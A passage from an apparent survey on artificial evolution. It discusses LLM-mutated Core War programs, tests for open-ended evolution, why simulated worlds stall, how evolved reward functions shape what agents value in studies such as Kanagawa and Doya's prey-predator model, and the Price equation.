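Fitness(*wᵢ*) = Σ over steps τ of (*N*/𝒯) × *Aᵢ*(τ) / Σⱼ *Aⱼ*(τ)

where *A*(τ) is 1 if a warrior is alive at step τ and 0 if it is not. The survivors at each step share a fixed amount of fitness. If two warriors both last the whole battle, each scores 1. If one kills the other halfway through, the killer scores 1.5 and the victim 0.5. Staying alive pays, and it pays more when the opponent is dead.

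Random changes to a Core War program usually break it, so Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2025, write the mutations. They gave the model a parent program and a manual for the programming language, and asked it to modify the program in ways that might improve it. They did not tell it how the parent had performed in battle, so all the feedback came from selection.

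Selection used a method called MAP-Elites, which stores warriors in a grid, with at most one per cell. One axis records how many processes a warrior starts, and the other records how much of the memory it uses. The program repeatedly picks a warrior from the grid at random, has the language model alter it, tests the result in battle, and puts it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a less fit warrior. A mediocre warrior with an unusual style can therefore survive and later give rise to a good one. When Kumar and colleagues merged the grid into a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

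#### Specialists and generalists

They first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved specialists beat or tied 283 of them, and beat 89 per cent outright. A warrior that the language model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7 per cent on average, and taking the best of eight attempts raised the collective figure to 22 per cent. Selection explains some of the difference, but each specialist also came from 1,000 steps of search, compared with eight attempts for the baseline.

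The specialists were narrow. On average, any one of them beat or tied only 27.9 per cent of the human programs.

Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors and tested the results on 317 human-written programs. With more rounds, the warriors beat or tied a larger share of these programs on average. One evolved warrior beat 80 per cent of them and beat or tied almost 85 per cent. Circling also decreased when each new warrior faced the last ten champions instead of only the last one. There were 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors trios, in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*.

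#### Does convergence count against open-endedness?

As the warriors became more general, they also performed more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against the human programs, and these scores varied less and less across the 96 runs. Within each run, behaviour also changed more slowly as the rounds went on. The code, however, stayed about as varied across runs, which they measured by using another model to turn each program's text into a list of numbers.

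Convergence towards one general-purpose way of fighting appears to count against open-endedness, but the slowing within each run is partly built into the algorithm. The tenth champion faces ten old warriors and the eleventh faces eleven, so each addition changes the task less than the one before, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

They found the convergence between runs more surprising, and compared it to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. Convergence doesn't necessarily mean that a population has stopped producing new strategies, since life on Earth evolved eyes several times and went on producing new forms. The measure may also exaggerate the convergence, because warriors that beat nearly all the human programs will have similar lists of scores even if they win by different methods.

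The language model that mutated the programs is another possible cause. The same model wrote every change in all 96 runs, and Gurkan and colleagues found that language models tend to return to the same program structures even without selection. The variety in the code stayed steady, which is evidence against this explanation, though names and comments could account for some of that variety. A neutral control would help separate the two causes, but Kumar and colleagues did not run one.

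The convergence was also weak. It appeared only in statistics over many runs, and if the fitted trend held, full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. This is modest evidence that the algorithm is approaching a robust solution to a fixed game, but much weaker evidence about coevolution in general, because the old warriors cannot respond to the new ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at once in a shared memory, which would be a better test.

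### How to tell whether novelty continues

Researchers do not fully agree on how to define open-ended evolution, and they have two main sets of measures for it, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025).

#### Activity and its shadow

The older set grew out of work by Mark Bedau and Norman Packard in the early 1990s. Their idea was that an innovation matters if it persists and stays in use. A researcher first chooses what to count as a component, such as a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species, and gives each component a counter. The counter goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. Three statistics follow:

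- Diversity, *D*, is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the average counter value among them, so total activity is diversity times mean activity.
- New activity measures how many components have just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful.

A useless component can also last a long time by luck. To control for this, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, ran a neutral "shadow" population beside the real one. The shadow had matching births and deaths, but survival in it was random, as in Yaeger's lockstep runs in Polyworld. They counted activity in the real population as adaptive only to the extent that it exceeded the shadow's.

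Bedau and colleagues applied the statistics to Echo, a simulated world where agents fight, trade and mate, and to the fossil record. They sorted the results into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Echo's neutral shadows |
| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
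| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Families in the fossil record |

Echo never reached class 3 at any setting the researchers tried, and they suspected that no artificial system of the time would. They count a quantity as unbounded only if it keeps growing at least in proportion to time, so one that grows forever but ever more slowly, like a logarithm, counts as bounded. No finite run can prove that either kind of growth continues forever.

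The comparison with life is less reliable than the table makes it look. The fossil record has no shadow run, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. Recent fossils are also easier to find than old ones, which makes diversity seem to grow faster than it did.

#### Geb passes the test

Geb, a 20 × 20 grid of agents that can turn, move, kill and mate, was the first artificial system to reach class 3. Each agent's genome is a string of bits containing rules for growing its neural network. In every run, the first species to dominate spun in tight circles while trying to fight and mate at once. Signals from neighbours' networks kept its members moving. Then "rebels" appeared that could turn to face a spinning agent and attack it. Alastair Channon analysed one rebel and found that it used those same signals to find its target.

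After his system Geb passed the test, Channon looked for faults in the test in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006). He found that the shadow drifts further from the real population during a run, until it no longer shows what random survival would do to that population, and that a single component that never disappears can keep raising mean activity indefinitely. So he reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 time steps, subtracted its activity from the real population's component by component, and looked at the median as well as the mean. Geb still showed unbounded activity in a typical run. Of the 20 runs, three effectively died out and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

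However, Geb's result is hard to interpret. The world holds at most 400 agents with 20 neurons each, which limits both diversity and the size of each agent's network. The statistics show that useful genetic rules kept accumulating, but Channon acknowledged that he could not in practice identify the new behaviours that appeared after the early species.

A simulation can seem open-ended until its activity is compared with that of a shadow, a version in which survival is random. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran a predator-prey simulation 20 times, for 2 million steps each. Judged by eye, raw activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 runs, but none passed after the researchers subtracted the shadow's activity. New activity was then mostly zero, and total activity fell below zero, which means that components lasted longer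 under random survival than under selection. The researchers counted single gene values, such as a speed of 3, as components, and they note that the result might differ for whole individuals or species.

#### Four scales in place of one verdict

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues argued in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019) that classifying systems as open-ended or not had been largely unproductive. They pointed out that even Channon's median will rise forever if just over half of a population's components persist unchanged. They proposed measuring four things separately: whether the population's genetic information keeps changing, whether the population produces forms that have not appeared before, whether its most complex members become more complex, and whether it supports many coexisting types.

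A filter that counts only organisms with living descendants after a set number of generations is easier to apply than a shadow run, and it removes most short-lived mutants. But some lineages survive that long by luck, so the filter controls for drift less well than a shadow run does.

Complexity seems to be the hardest of these to sustain. In *Genesis* (2026), a platform for evolution without a fitness function, evolution counts as "sustained" if, in the median case, at least 10 per cent of genetic changes last more than 500 generations. It counts as open-ended only if the organisms' expressed traits keep getting more complex, as judged by how hard they are to compress. No experiment had met the second standard by July 2026.

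#### Novel and learnable to an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, took a different approach. They define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who examines a series of artifacts, which might be organisms, game strategies or aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact *T* after studying the artifacts up to time *t*. The series is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

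- It is novel. For every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Whatever the observer has learned so far, something harder to predict is still to come.
- It is learnable. For every *T* and every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Studying more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static is not open-ended because it stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels stays novel but is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The rock-paper-scissors population is not open-ended either, since an observer who has watched a few cycles can predict the rest.

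The answer depends on who is watching and for how long. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to an alien with vast knowledge of flight. The agent AdA learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

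This definition does not require a population or selection. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human Go players, as open-ended within its narrow domain. Geb passed the activity test but did not produce later behaviours that its designer could recognise as new. A claim that evolution keeps producing new strategies therefore needs evidence that the system both passes the activity test and meets this definition.

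### Why runs stall

Most artificial worlds eventually stop producing anything new. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2002) describes Tierra and Avida as producing a rich variety of organisms at first and then petering out. *Digital Genesis* (2015) reports the same pattern in many digital worlds, with an early burst of activity followed by a nearly stable state. Researchers have three main explanations, and more than one could apply to the same world.

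Perhaps the world is too simple, and its inhabitants run out of problems. In the Avida experiment, a program that could solve all nine logic problems had none left to evolve towards. Hide-and-seek offers some support, because Baker and colleagues saw fewer stages when they varied the layout of walls and objects less. AdA's 25 billion task variants suggest that having many problems is not enough if they are too similar.

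The best experimental evidence comes from Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that Lisa Soros used to test proposed conditions for open-endedness. An agent there can reproduce only after finding a place that matches its own colours. It then settles there and changes the colours that later agents meet, so each new kind of agent can create places where other kinds can reproduce. Soros removed each of three conditions in a separate control: the requirement to find a match before reproducing, the creation of new opportunities by new kinds of agent, and the agents' control over where they go. According to Dolson and colleagues, she found strong evidence that Chromaria needed all three to keep changing and producing novelty. Most of this literature lacks causal tests like this one, but it covers only one world.

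A second explanation is that the representation is too limited. Even if a world keeps producing new problems, organisms cannot solve them if their genomes cannot encode the solutions. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) lists the capacity to produce more complex offspring as one of five requirements. Soros and Kenneth Stanley had earlier proposed, as their fourth condition, that the system's encoding must not limit an organism's potential complexity, but Soros's three controls did not test this. In de Pinho and Sinapayen's simulation, a genome is mostly a short list of numbers such as speed and lifespan, so a mutation can make an agent faster but cannot give it a new kind of action. Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's plateau partly to the size of its network and partly to its tasks, but the plateau alone is not enough to determine how much each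 contributed.

An expressive language is not enough to keep a population producing new strategies. Core War's language can in principle express any computation, but its warriors' behaviour changed more slowly as the rounds went on, partly because their opponents were frozen.

The population may also be too small, or the run too short. Channon blamed Geb's failures on small populations. In an earlier set of runs, a harmful mutation spread through a population's only species and left it unable to reproduce. When he added a few agents from other runs, they quickly replaced that species, which suggests that a world large enough for several species would have recovered. In Bejjani and colleagues' experiments, populations in larger worlds were less prone to extinction and discovered mining more reliably.

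These results show that size helps a population survive and find a particular behaviour, but not that a larger population keeps finding new ones. Taylor accepts that scale could be part of the explanation but thinks the design of these worlds is a more basic obstacle, and that self-reproduction, heritable mutation and selection are not enough on their own. For example, a population of 60,000 of Bejjani and colleagues' foragers can discover how to commute between land and sea. Even 60 billion of them could not evolve a memory of where the water was, because mutation changes only the weights of their networks, which have nowhere to store a memory.

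## When evolution sets the reward function, what do agents come to value?

The foragers that evolved to commute between sea and land inherit a complete policy, so a researcher can infer their goals only from their movements, which many different goals could explain. Researchers get better evidence when agents inherit a reward function and must learn during their lives how to earn the reward. If the reward function is a short list of numbers in the agent's genome, the researcher can read it directly.

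### Two loops

Learning inside evolution has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns to collect more reward, and in the outer loop, selection changes the reward functions that later generations inherit.

Selection acts on the inherited numbers that set an agent's rewards only through what the agent learns to do because of them. Suppose two newborn agents in a dry environment differ in one such number, which makes drinking rewarding for the first but not the second. The first learns the way to the lake, while the second drinks only by accident and dies young. A generation later, more agents find drinking rewarding, though none has learned anything about reproduction.

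*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a reward function as aligned with evolution if maximising the reward also maximises the agent's fitness. Selection slowly improves this alignment but has no fixed reward function to settle on, because a reward that works well in one generation can work badly in the next if the food moves or the predators change. Evolving reward functions also takes a lot of computation, because testing each one takes a whole lifetime of learning.

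### Evaluation networks and hunger signals

The first well-known system of this kind came from Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network chose its moves, and the evaluation network scored its current situation. Learning made a move more likely in similar situations if the score rose afterward, and less likely if it fell. Offspring inherited starting weights for both networks, but only the action network changed during an agent's life. The evaluation network was therefore an evolved reward function, and *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) describes its contents as the agent's innate goals.

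Ackley and Littman reported few of their settings, released no code and ran no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world, which has plants to eat, carnivores, walls that hurt on impact and trees to hide in. They ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent, stopped every trial at 2,000 steps, and measured how long the population lasted:

| Agents with neural networks | Average survival of the population (steps) |
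|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random walk, no network | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Most of the benefit came from learning. Adding inheritance to learning increased the benefit by about 60 steps. Agents that evolved without learning did slightly worse than agents that wandered at random, perhaps because selection had little time to work in 2,000 steps. Evolved values can't explain all of the benefit, because the "learning only" agents inherited nothing from successful parents and still outlasted agents with fixed random weights.

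Survival times also don't show which situations the evaluation networks scored highly. A network can combine 28 inputs, and its weights are hard to interpret. Partly for this reason, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tried agents controlled by short lists of weighted rules, which are easier to read in principle. Those populations lasted even longer, averaging 1,277 steps with both learning and evolution.

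Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* (2001), gave their agents explicit motivations. The agents lived in a row of 900 cells where grass grew at random, and each had two internal signals that depended on its energy, *R*:

- motivation to find food = max((*R*₀ − *R*) / *R*₀, 0)
- motivation to mate = min(*R* / *R*₁, 1)

*R*₀ is a comfortable level of energy and *R*₁ is half of it. An agent with a quarter of the comfortable level has a food motivation of 0.75 and a mating motivation of 0.5.

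Burtsev and colleagues wrote the formulas for both motivations and never let them mutate, so evolution could change only how agents used them. The founders all had the same simple instincts, such as eating any grass they saw and trying to mate with any neighbour, and their networks ignored both motivation signals. Their descendants stopped mating when they were low on energy and mainly sought mates when they had plenty. The agents didn't learn during their lives, so these behaviours were reflexes that the motivations switched on and off.

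When food was very scarce, populations died out with or without motivations. With a moderate amount of food, only the population with motivations survived. When food was abundant, both survived, but the one with motivations grew larger. Burtsev and colleagues conclude that motivations help evolution find better control systems. However, motivations were also the agents' only way of sensing their own energy, so the experiment may only show that sensing it is useful.

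### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

In both of these worlds the agents' rewards or motivations had some connection to staying alive, but neither project asked what the ideal reward would be. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), gave a formal answer. For a learning agent *A*, a set of possible reward functions 𝓡 and a range of environments, the optimal reward function is

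*r*\* = argmax over *r* in 𝓡 of E[ *F*(*h*) ]

Here *h* is the complete history of one life, in which agent *A* learns from reward *r* in a randomly drawn environment, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness the agent achieves. To test a reward function, a researcher puts an untrained agent in a random environment, records its fitness over one lifetime, and repeats this many times. The best reward function is the one that produces the highest average fitness.

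The set 𝓡 includes the reward function that rewards the agent for fitness as it accrues. The optimal reward function therefore does at least as well as this one, and may do better.

In the hungry-thirsty task, the best reward function punished thirst, although only eating counted as fitness. Agents received −0.05 when hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when hungry but not thirsty, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04. Only a narrow range of penalties around that value improved fitness. Singh and colleagues found that with some other reward functions, agents spent far more of their time free of thirst but too little of it eating.

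In a second task, agents learned to open boxes before doing so was useful. Two boxes stood in a small grid and were empty for the first half of each agent's life. In the second half, closed boxes held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it as soon as it opened the box. The best reward function penalized hunger less when a box was half open (−0.01 rather than −0.05), so agents spent the first 10,000 steps opening boxes and already knew how to get the food when it arrived. During the first half of its life, an agent therefore appeared to have a goal that did nothing for its fitness.

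The largest difference came in a world with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors, and the agent could not see it until it was standing on it. The agent planned its moves with a model built from experience, but the model did not keep track of which corridors it had just checked, so it kept predicting food where it had found food before. Over 10,000 steps, agents with three different rewards ate the following numbers of worms:

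| Reward | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|
| 1 for eating, 0 otherwise | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the agent had not done recently in the same place. Agents rewarded only for eating got stuck, while agents with the best reward function searched the corridors systematically because they were, in effect, very curious. This curiosity made up for a fault in how the agents learned. An agent with a good memory for corridors would have needed less of it, so the best reward function depends on the learner as well as the world.

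Singh, Lewis and colleagues accept that a direct reward for fitness would be enough for an agent that lived long enough in a stable world it could fully observe. They did not evolve any of these rewards. For the boxes task, they tried 54,000 reward functions, using values they had picked by experience. Their results show which rewards selection would favour if they arose, but not that a population of mutating agents would find them.

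### Capture the flag

Google's DeepMind used the two loops to train agents to play team capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). The map changed every game, and the team with more flag captures after five minutes won. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a win or a loss gives very little information about which of the thousands of actions in a game were good.

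The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag. Each of the 30 agents in the population had its own rule, *w*, for converting points into reward, and the two loops had different objectives:

- Inner loop: learn a policy that maximises E[ Σₜ γᵗ *w*(ρₜ) ], where ρₜ is the points received at step *t* and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- Outer loop: change *w*, along with settings such as the learning rate, to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins.

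The outer loop replaced weak agents with mutated copies of stronger ones. The evolved agents considerably outperformed strong human players, while agents with a hand-tuned reward function levelled off below them. The evolved reward probably accounts for only part of this difference, because the evolved agents also had a more elaborate memory and trained in a varied population.

In DeepMind's (2019) experiment, the game's designers had already chosen flag capture as an event that earned points. Evolution adjusted how much that event was worth to the agents, with winning as an explicit fitness function. DeepMind therefore overstated what evolved when it wrote that the internal rewards let agents "generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag".

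It is also hard to tell how much of any agent's behaviour came from its own reward. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes this method, population-based training, as Lamarckian, because the copy receives what the stronger agent has learned as well as its settings. (The biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.) An agent might therefore guard its base because its current reward favours doing so, or because it received the skill from an agent with a different reward.

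Inherited values can also change in a Lamarckian way. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024), a simulated animal inherits its mother's reward weights and her expectations of how much reward each will bring. It updates both from its own experience and passes the updated versions on to its offspring. The population gave up a behaviour that its reward function had favoured at first but that turned out to be harmful. Values can follow a changing world faster this way, but the result is harder to attribute to selection, because the weights can shift even if every mother has the same number of offspring.

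A simpler experiment shows why an agent's values may not include the outcome that selection favours. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, divided the screen of the game Pong into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own. Each reward function gave 0 or 1 for having the ball in each region, so there were eight possible functions. The researchers selected for three different outcomes. The function that survived selection for winning rewarded the agent when the ball was behind the opponent. The one that survived selection for long rallies also rewarded it when the ball was between the paddles.

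When selection favored losing, the surviving reward function gave no reward at all. The agent had nothing to gain, so it never learned to play and lost. Several other reward functions were about as good at losing, and the algorithm broke ties at random, so this exact result means little. But it is a clear case of selection for an outcome producing an agent that did not value that outcome or anything else.

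### Prey, predators and company

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) comes closest to showing what evolution makes agents value when nobody scores them. Kanagawa and Doya asked how fear evolves. An animal can't learn from being eaten, so an innate dislike of predators helps it avoid them.

#### How the animals live and die

Prey and predators are discs that push themselves around a walled square. Prey eat pieces of food, which reappear at random places, and predators eat prey by touching them with their mouths. The square holds at most 450 prey and 50 predators. At each step, an animal's energy changes as follows:

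- Prey: energy gained = pieces of food eaten − cost of movement − cost of staying alive
- Predator: energy gained = 60 per cent of the energy of any prey eaten − cost of movement − cost of staying alive

An animal dies if its energy falls below zero. It can also die at random at any step, and this becomes more likely with age and when its energy is low. Reproduction needs only one parent and is also a matter of chance. The probability of giving birth at a given step is

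*b*(*e*) = κ / (1 + exp(ζ − β*e*))

where *e* is the animal's energy and the other symbols are constants. The curve is S-shaped, so the probability is close to zero at low energy and then climbs towards a ceiling. Kanagawa and Doya set the constants so that prey need about 20 to 30 units of energy to reproduce and predators about 240 to 260. Selection is therefore implicit.

Each animal learns from a reward with four terms:

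*r* = *w*₁*n* + 0.01 *w*₂*m* + 0.1 *w*₃*p* + 0.1 *w*₄*q*

Here *n* is the number of food items or prey the animal has just eaten, and *m* is its effort as a share of the maximum. *p* is the closeness of the nearest prey it can see, from 0 (none in range) to 1 (touching), and *q* is the same for the nearest predator. The four weights are the animal's genes. They start close to zero, and each child inherits its parent's weights with random noise, which is usually small but occasionally large.

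Suppose a prey has a food weight of 10 and a predator weight of −20. Eating one piece of food gives it a reward of 10. Each step with a predator in view at a closeness of 0.5 gives it a reward of 0.1 × (−20) × 0.5 = −1, so ten such steps cancel out the reward from one piece of food. If the predator weight were +20, the same ten steps would give it as much reward as the food.

The reward does not include energy, survival or offspring. Children inherit nothing that their parents learned. Each starts with a random neural network and has to learn how to move, find food and deal with others. This makes the evidence cleaner than in capture the flag, because inherited differences in behaviour can come only from differences in the four weights.

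#### What evolved in five runs

Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard world five times with different random seeds, for 10.24 million steps each. Each run produced 473 to 501 generations of prey but only 47 to 59 of predators.

Food became rewarding for both species. In every run, prey also came to find movement rewarding, while predators came to like it in some runs and dislike it in others. Hunting is hard and meals are rare, so a predator may do better to save its energy.

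In three of the five runs, most prey came to dislike seeing predators. In the other two (seeds 2 and 4), most came to like it. The prey in those two runs also evolved a strong liking for the sight of other prey, which Kanagawa and Doya call a social reward because it draws animals into groups. They suggest that living in groups protected these prey well enough to make individual fear unnecessary. That could explain why most prey in these runs didn't dislike seeing predators, but not why they came to like it.

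The predators' values changed with those of their prey. Predators usually evolved to like seeing prey, but in seeds 2 and 4 the reward weight for seeing prey stayed near zero. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that these predators may have had less need to be attracted to prey because the prey were attracted to them. Predators also tended to like seeing other predators, perhaps because following one leads to places with more prey.

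#### Two sets of values in one population

Seed 1 gives the best evidence that these values matter for behaviour. About 5 million steps into the run, the prey's family tree split into two branches. Most animals in the first branch liked seeing predators, while most in the second disliked it. Kanagawa and Doya measured the behaviour of both branches from 6 million steps on and found that animals in the first lived in larger groups, while those in the second were alone more often and turned away more sharply when a predator was close.

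The two branches coexisted for millions of steps, until the fearful one overtook the other between 8 and 9 million steps. Most prey born after 9 million steps disliked both predators and company, but a smaller cluster that liked company remained. Family trees from the other four runs also contained some animals that liked predators and others that disliked them, in different proportions.

Frequency dependence could keep both kinds alive. Liking company protects prey only if there are enough others to join, and a loner may do well while predators are hunting the group. Kanagawa and Doya similarly suggest that strategies opposed to the majority's can be effective, but they did not test this. Ray's method of growing chosen types together would test it if the two kinds started in different proportions.

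#### Changing the danger

Kanagawa and Doya then changed the environment to see how this would affect the prey's values. They excluded runs that ended in extinction from the comparison.

| Change | Runs compared | What happened to the prey's values |
|---|---|---|
| Larger predator mouths | 5 of 6 | Stronger dislike of predators, more liking for company, less for food |
| More food | 5 of 13 | Most came to like seeing predators |
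| Less food | 5 of 6 | Little change in fear, and more came to dislike company |
| Pits instead of predators | 5 of 7 | All five populations came to like being near pits |

The populations evolved to find pits attractive, even though many animals died near them and each fall took 10 units of energy, about ten meals' worth. An engineer designing these animals would surely have given pits a negative weight. The attraction probably evolved because the food near the pits was worth the risk. The pits were fixed in place, and uneaten food built up around them, where fewer animals went. A well-fed animal could also survive several falls.

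The experiment shows that a harmful thing can become attractive if the benefits of approaching it outweigh the harm. Kanagawa and Doya also conclude that active hunters play a special part in the evolution of fear, but the pits differ from predators in too many ways to establish this. Pits don't move or multiply, they usually don't kill, and they have food around them. Pits with no extra food nearby would be a fairer comparison.

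In most of the five runs, large-mouthed predators evolved a negative weight on eating, so their reward function penalized catching prey. They may still have caught enough by bumping into prey while pursuing other rewards. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this aversion kept the predators from wiping out their food supply. In the run they left out, predators with a strong appetite for prey died out after the prey population collapsed.

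However, selection among individuals can't easily explain restraint that benefits the whole population, because a greedier predator would get the extra meals while all the others shared the harm. Dropping the run in which the greedy predators died out also makes restraint look more common than it was. The standard runs lasted only about fifty predator generations, so the restraint could also be due to drift.

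#### How much of this is selection?

Kanagawa and Doya did not report a neutral control, and without one the evidence for selection is stronger for some weights than for others. If a weight were equally likely to evolve in either direction, it would come out positive in all five runs only once in 32 times. The weights for food and pits were both positive in all five runs, so they pass this rough test. The predator weight went one way in three runs and the other way in two, which is the most likely split by chance.

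The five standard runs are not enough to show that selection favoured fear. The runs with different mouth sizes are better evidence, because we wouldn't expect chance to make prey more fearful when predators were more dangerous. The two branches in seed 1 also behaved differently in ways that should affect survival. A lockstep run like Yaeger's in Polyworld would show how far the weights drift without selection.

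### Several values, one selection pressure

Every prey in the standard world faced the same rules about energy, birth and death, but some populations came to dislike predators and others came to like them. In seed 1, animals with opposite values lived in the same square at the same time. A researcher who knew exactly what selection favoured could have predicted that prey would like food, but not how they would feel about predators or each other. Different goals can meet the same selection pressure, and which ones evolve depends on chance, on what the other animals are doing and on which values arose first.

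Avoiding predators and seeking company may serve fitness, but the animal finds them rewarding in themselves, like relief from thirst in the hungry-thirsty task. A prey that likes company is rewarded for being near others even if the group is starving.

The reward is also narrower than the word "fear" implies. A prey animal that dislikes predators has inherited a dislike of a sensor reading that usually accompanied danger in its ancestors' world. The sensors cover only the 120 degrees in front of the animal, so it can end the penalty by turning its back. The predator term of the reward is then the same whether the animal stands still or escapes. Turning away and then running is a good way to escape, and these prey probably do run, since they also find movement rewarding.

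The fixed sum of four terms also limits which values can evolve. In Kanagawa and Doya's equation, enough food can make up for any number of predators, and a meal is worth the same to a full animal as to a starving one. Hamidi and Deacon argue that drives in living things often work differently. An animal must keep its body temperature within lethal limits rather than maximise it. They show that a goal such as gathering food while keeping risk below some limit can be impossible to express as a single reward to maximise. If they are right, evolution in this simulation could at best approximate such a goal.

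Kanagawa and Doya chose the four things that an animal could value. Evolution set the sign and size of the weight on each, and some of the results surprised them, but no prey could have evolved to value its own children or a full stomach, because the reward equation has no term for either. Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks could assign value to many more kinds of situation, but they are much harder to interpret than four weights on things the experimenters chose.

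## Can fitness serve as an agent's top-level goal?

Kanagawa and Doya's reward equation has no term for an animal's own children. With such a term, an agent could find only offspring rewarding and treat food, safety and company as ways of getting them. Fitness would then be its top-level goal. Evolution might seem likely to produce agents like this, because selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants.

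That expectation conflates two claims. The first, that selection maximises fitness, is about how a population changes over generations. The second, that evolved agents pursue fitness, is about what steers a single agent during its life. Huneman (2020) observes in *Exploring the Conceptual Foundations of Post‑Hamiltonian Evolutionary Biology* that biologists often talk as if natural selection were choosing traits, or as if organisms were deciding on the most adaptive strategy. This language suggests both claims, but either could be true without the other. Reflex foragers can become fitter for a thousand generations without any forager representing its offspring, and an agent could spend its life trying to copy itself while its population dies out.

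### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, working in London, published an equation that splits evolutionary change into two parts. The average value of a trait can change because individuals with more of it leave more (or fewer) offspring, and because offspring differ from their parents. In symbols:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is an individual's trait value, *w* is its number of offspring, and Δ*z* is its offspring's average trait value minus its own. A bar or an E means an average over the population. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

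The first term is the selection term and the second is the transmission term. In Okasha's example of a population that meets the conditions for selection but doesn't change, the selection term is positive and the transmission term cancels it exactly.

The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for weights or prompts as well as genes. It also holds when the trait didn't cause the extra offspring. In a neutral run, for example, the covariance is zero on average but can be positive in any one generation by chance. The equation also doesn't imply that fitness increases.

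### A prisoner's dilemma

Suppose agents meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent has one offspring per point, and offspring behave exactly like their parents.

In a population with 90 per cent cooperators, the average payoffs are:

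- Cooperators: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7
- Defectors: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6
- Everyone: 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89

To use the Price equation, let *z* be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. The transmission term is zero because offspring copy their parents. The covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (2.7 − 4.6) = −0.171, and dividing by 2.89 gives −0.059. The share of cooperators therefore falls from 90 to about 84 per cent in one generation, and it keeps falling:

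| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 1% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

If *p* is the share of cooperators, a defector earns 1 + *p* more than a cooperator, so cooperators decline whatever the mix. The mean payoff is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which falls as *p* falls, towards the lowest possible mean of 1. Selection favoured the fitter type in every generation, but average fitness dropped by almost two-thirds, without any drift, mutation or change in the rules.

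*How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with first noticing that frequency-dependent selection can lower a population's mean fitness.

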